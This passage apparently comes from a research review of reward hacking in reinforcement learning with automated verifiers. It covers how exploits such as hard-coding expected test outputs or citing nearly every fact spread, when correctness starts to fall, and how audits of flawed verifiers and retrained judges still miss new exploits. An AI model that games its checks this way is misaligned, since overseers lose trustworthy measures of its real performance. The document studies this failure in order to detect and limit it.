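The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lyu and colleagues compare patterns within a run, where every pattern faces the same learning rate and prompts, and their timing fit covers a single recipe. Exposure has no term for the learning rate or prompt order, so it can't account for the differences that Deng and colleagues found. The starting rate that Deng and colleagues criticize differs from exposure because it includes failed hacking attempts that earned no reward for passing and isn't multiplied by an acceptance rate. The studies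 also use different onset thresholds. Deng and colleagues set theirs at half of all rollouts, and a pattern can take off long before it reaches that level.

One of their results conflicts with exposure. In one version of the task, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. Most of the wrong programs that did so were ordinary failed attempts. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, yet they came to dominate training. Exposure would have favoured the ordinary failures. Hard-coding probably won out because it works on almost any problem, whereas a particular bug passes on only a few. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues planted could all be used on any problem, so their experiment didn't test this. Exposure may therefore need a further factor for how widely an exploit can be reused.

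*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also suggests that knowing where errors earn reward is not enough to predict that they will spread. A check of the tests before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (0.79 after controlling for difficulty), but wrong programs that were accepted did not become more common on average.

### When correctness starts to fall

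Even a spreading exploit can coexist with real improvement for a while. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives the exact condition under which it no longer does. With p again as the share of answers the judge accepts and q as the share of those that are hacks, correctness is C = p(1 − q), as long as the judge never rejects a correct answer. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, the product rule gives

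Ċ = (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇.

Correctness therefore falls exactly when

pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ.

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks take up more of the accepted answers. The right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of answers and 10% of those are hacks, so that 54% of all answers are correct. For every point that acceptance rises, the hacked share can then rise by up to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 points before correctness falls. At 90% acceptance with a hacked share of 40%, the limit is 0.67 points. Correctness can therefore start to fall even if hacking doesn't accelerate, because acceptance has little room left to grow.

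The hacked share, q, has to be pooled over all accepted answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90 of 100 answers to one prompt and 10 of 100 to another, and nine of the accepted answers to each are hacks. The pooled q is 18%, which gives the right overall share of correct answers, 41%. Averaging the two prompts' hacked shares (10% and 90%) would give a q of 50% and an overall share of only 25%.

The algebra holds for any training method. The paper also proves that if training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the inequality holds at some moment if and only if reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of the run. If the judge rejects some correct answers, p(1 − q) counts only the correct answers it accepts, so total correctness may not change in the same way.

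In small simulations, the course of training depended on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. The simplest case in the paper, which has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable weight, suggests an explanation. In that case, the hack's share of accepted answers grows only if the hack is already more common than the correct answer. Language models don't follow this rule, because their answers share weights. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, patterns that began in a few percent of answers could still take over.

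This condition identifies onset but doesn't forecast it, and a developer needs correctness labels to measure q. If 10% of 200 randomly chosen accepted answers are hacks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to follow a trend over many steps, but not to show exactly when onset occurs.

Labels can also help correct the training. When the researchers checked a quarter of accepted answers in their language-model task and used the results to adjust the updates, correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without the correction. But when *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applied the method to a programming task, the hacking rate still rose to 65% late in training. The correction leaves the judge's reward in place, so every step continues to reinforce hacks.

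### Auditing the judge without a policy

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* takes the judge's mistakes as given. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests whether measuring those mistakes before training predicts what will go wrong. In this second study, the policy explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which facts decided each case and score the explanation against those facts.

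The researchers damaged this exact verifier in several ways and audited each version on prepared explanations. The audit measures selection error (how often the verifier prefers the worse of two texts) and whether the verifier's scores are too high on average (which they call optimistic) or too low. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. The table shows one or two runs per verifier.

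| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 | improvement |
| Checks that the cited facts are enough, but not that they are needed | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 | policy cited nearly everything |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 | almost no learning |
| Misreads 15% of citations at random | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 | weaker learning signal |
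| Can't tell some related facts apart | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 | little or no harm |

The verifier with the largest selection error didn't cause the most damage, because it accepted nearly every explanation. In 137 of 150 steps, all the answers in a group had the same reward, so the policy learned nothing. The researchers therefore multiply selection error s by u, the share of steps in which rewards within the group differ. In their first set of runs, the loss of true reward compared with exact training was about 1.81·s·u for optimistic verifiers and 0.77·s·u for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the losses would be 0.18 and 0.08.

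These constants did not carry over to a second implementation. Optimistic errors again did more harm than pessimistic ones, but the verifier in the second row did less than half as much damage. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

The audit predicts the kind of failure and roughly how verifiers compare, but not the onset step. It has no equivalent of the production rate r. This omission may matter because a flaw in a verifier may do little until the policy is skilled enough to exploit it. The flawed verifier in the second row did almost no damage to one model, but the damage was 0.087 after more preliminary training had raised that model's starting score.

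### Exploits that nobody has listed

To calculate exposure, a developer needs a description of the exploit, a way to recognize it in the policy's answers, and an example to show the judge. Lyu and colleagues had all three for their 14 patterns, but they warn that larger policies may find others. Many exploits have no fixed form. In Wang's experiments, most were fluent solutions containing an ordinary mistake.

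Sampling more answers helps only with patterns the developer can recognize, and even then it may not be enough. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its true rate is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. At 256 rollouts per step, the exposure is then at most 0.19, far below that of any exploit that took off in the study. At the 8,000 rollouts per step of a large production run, the same pattern could earn up to six rewards per step, so 4,000 clean samples wouldn't rule out an exploit there, though nobody has tested whether the cutoff of 1.92 applies to batches that large.

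A developer with correctness labels could instead count every wrong answer the judge accepts, whatever its form. This count would measure the total exposure at the start of training, but it would not show which part will grow. It would also miss any exploit that the policy starts producing only during training.

A judge retrained on known exploits can still accept new ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers retrained a judge on the exploits a search had found. During training against it, the average number of falsely accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and the policy no longer collapsed. But a fresh search found new exploits, which the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.
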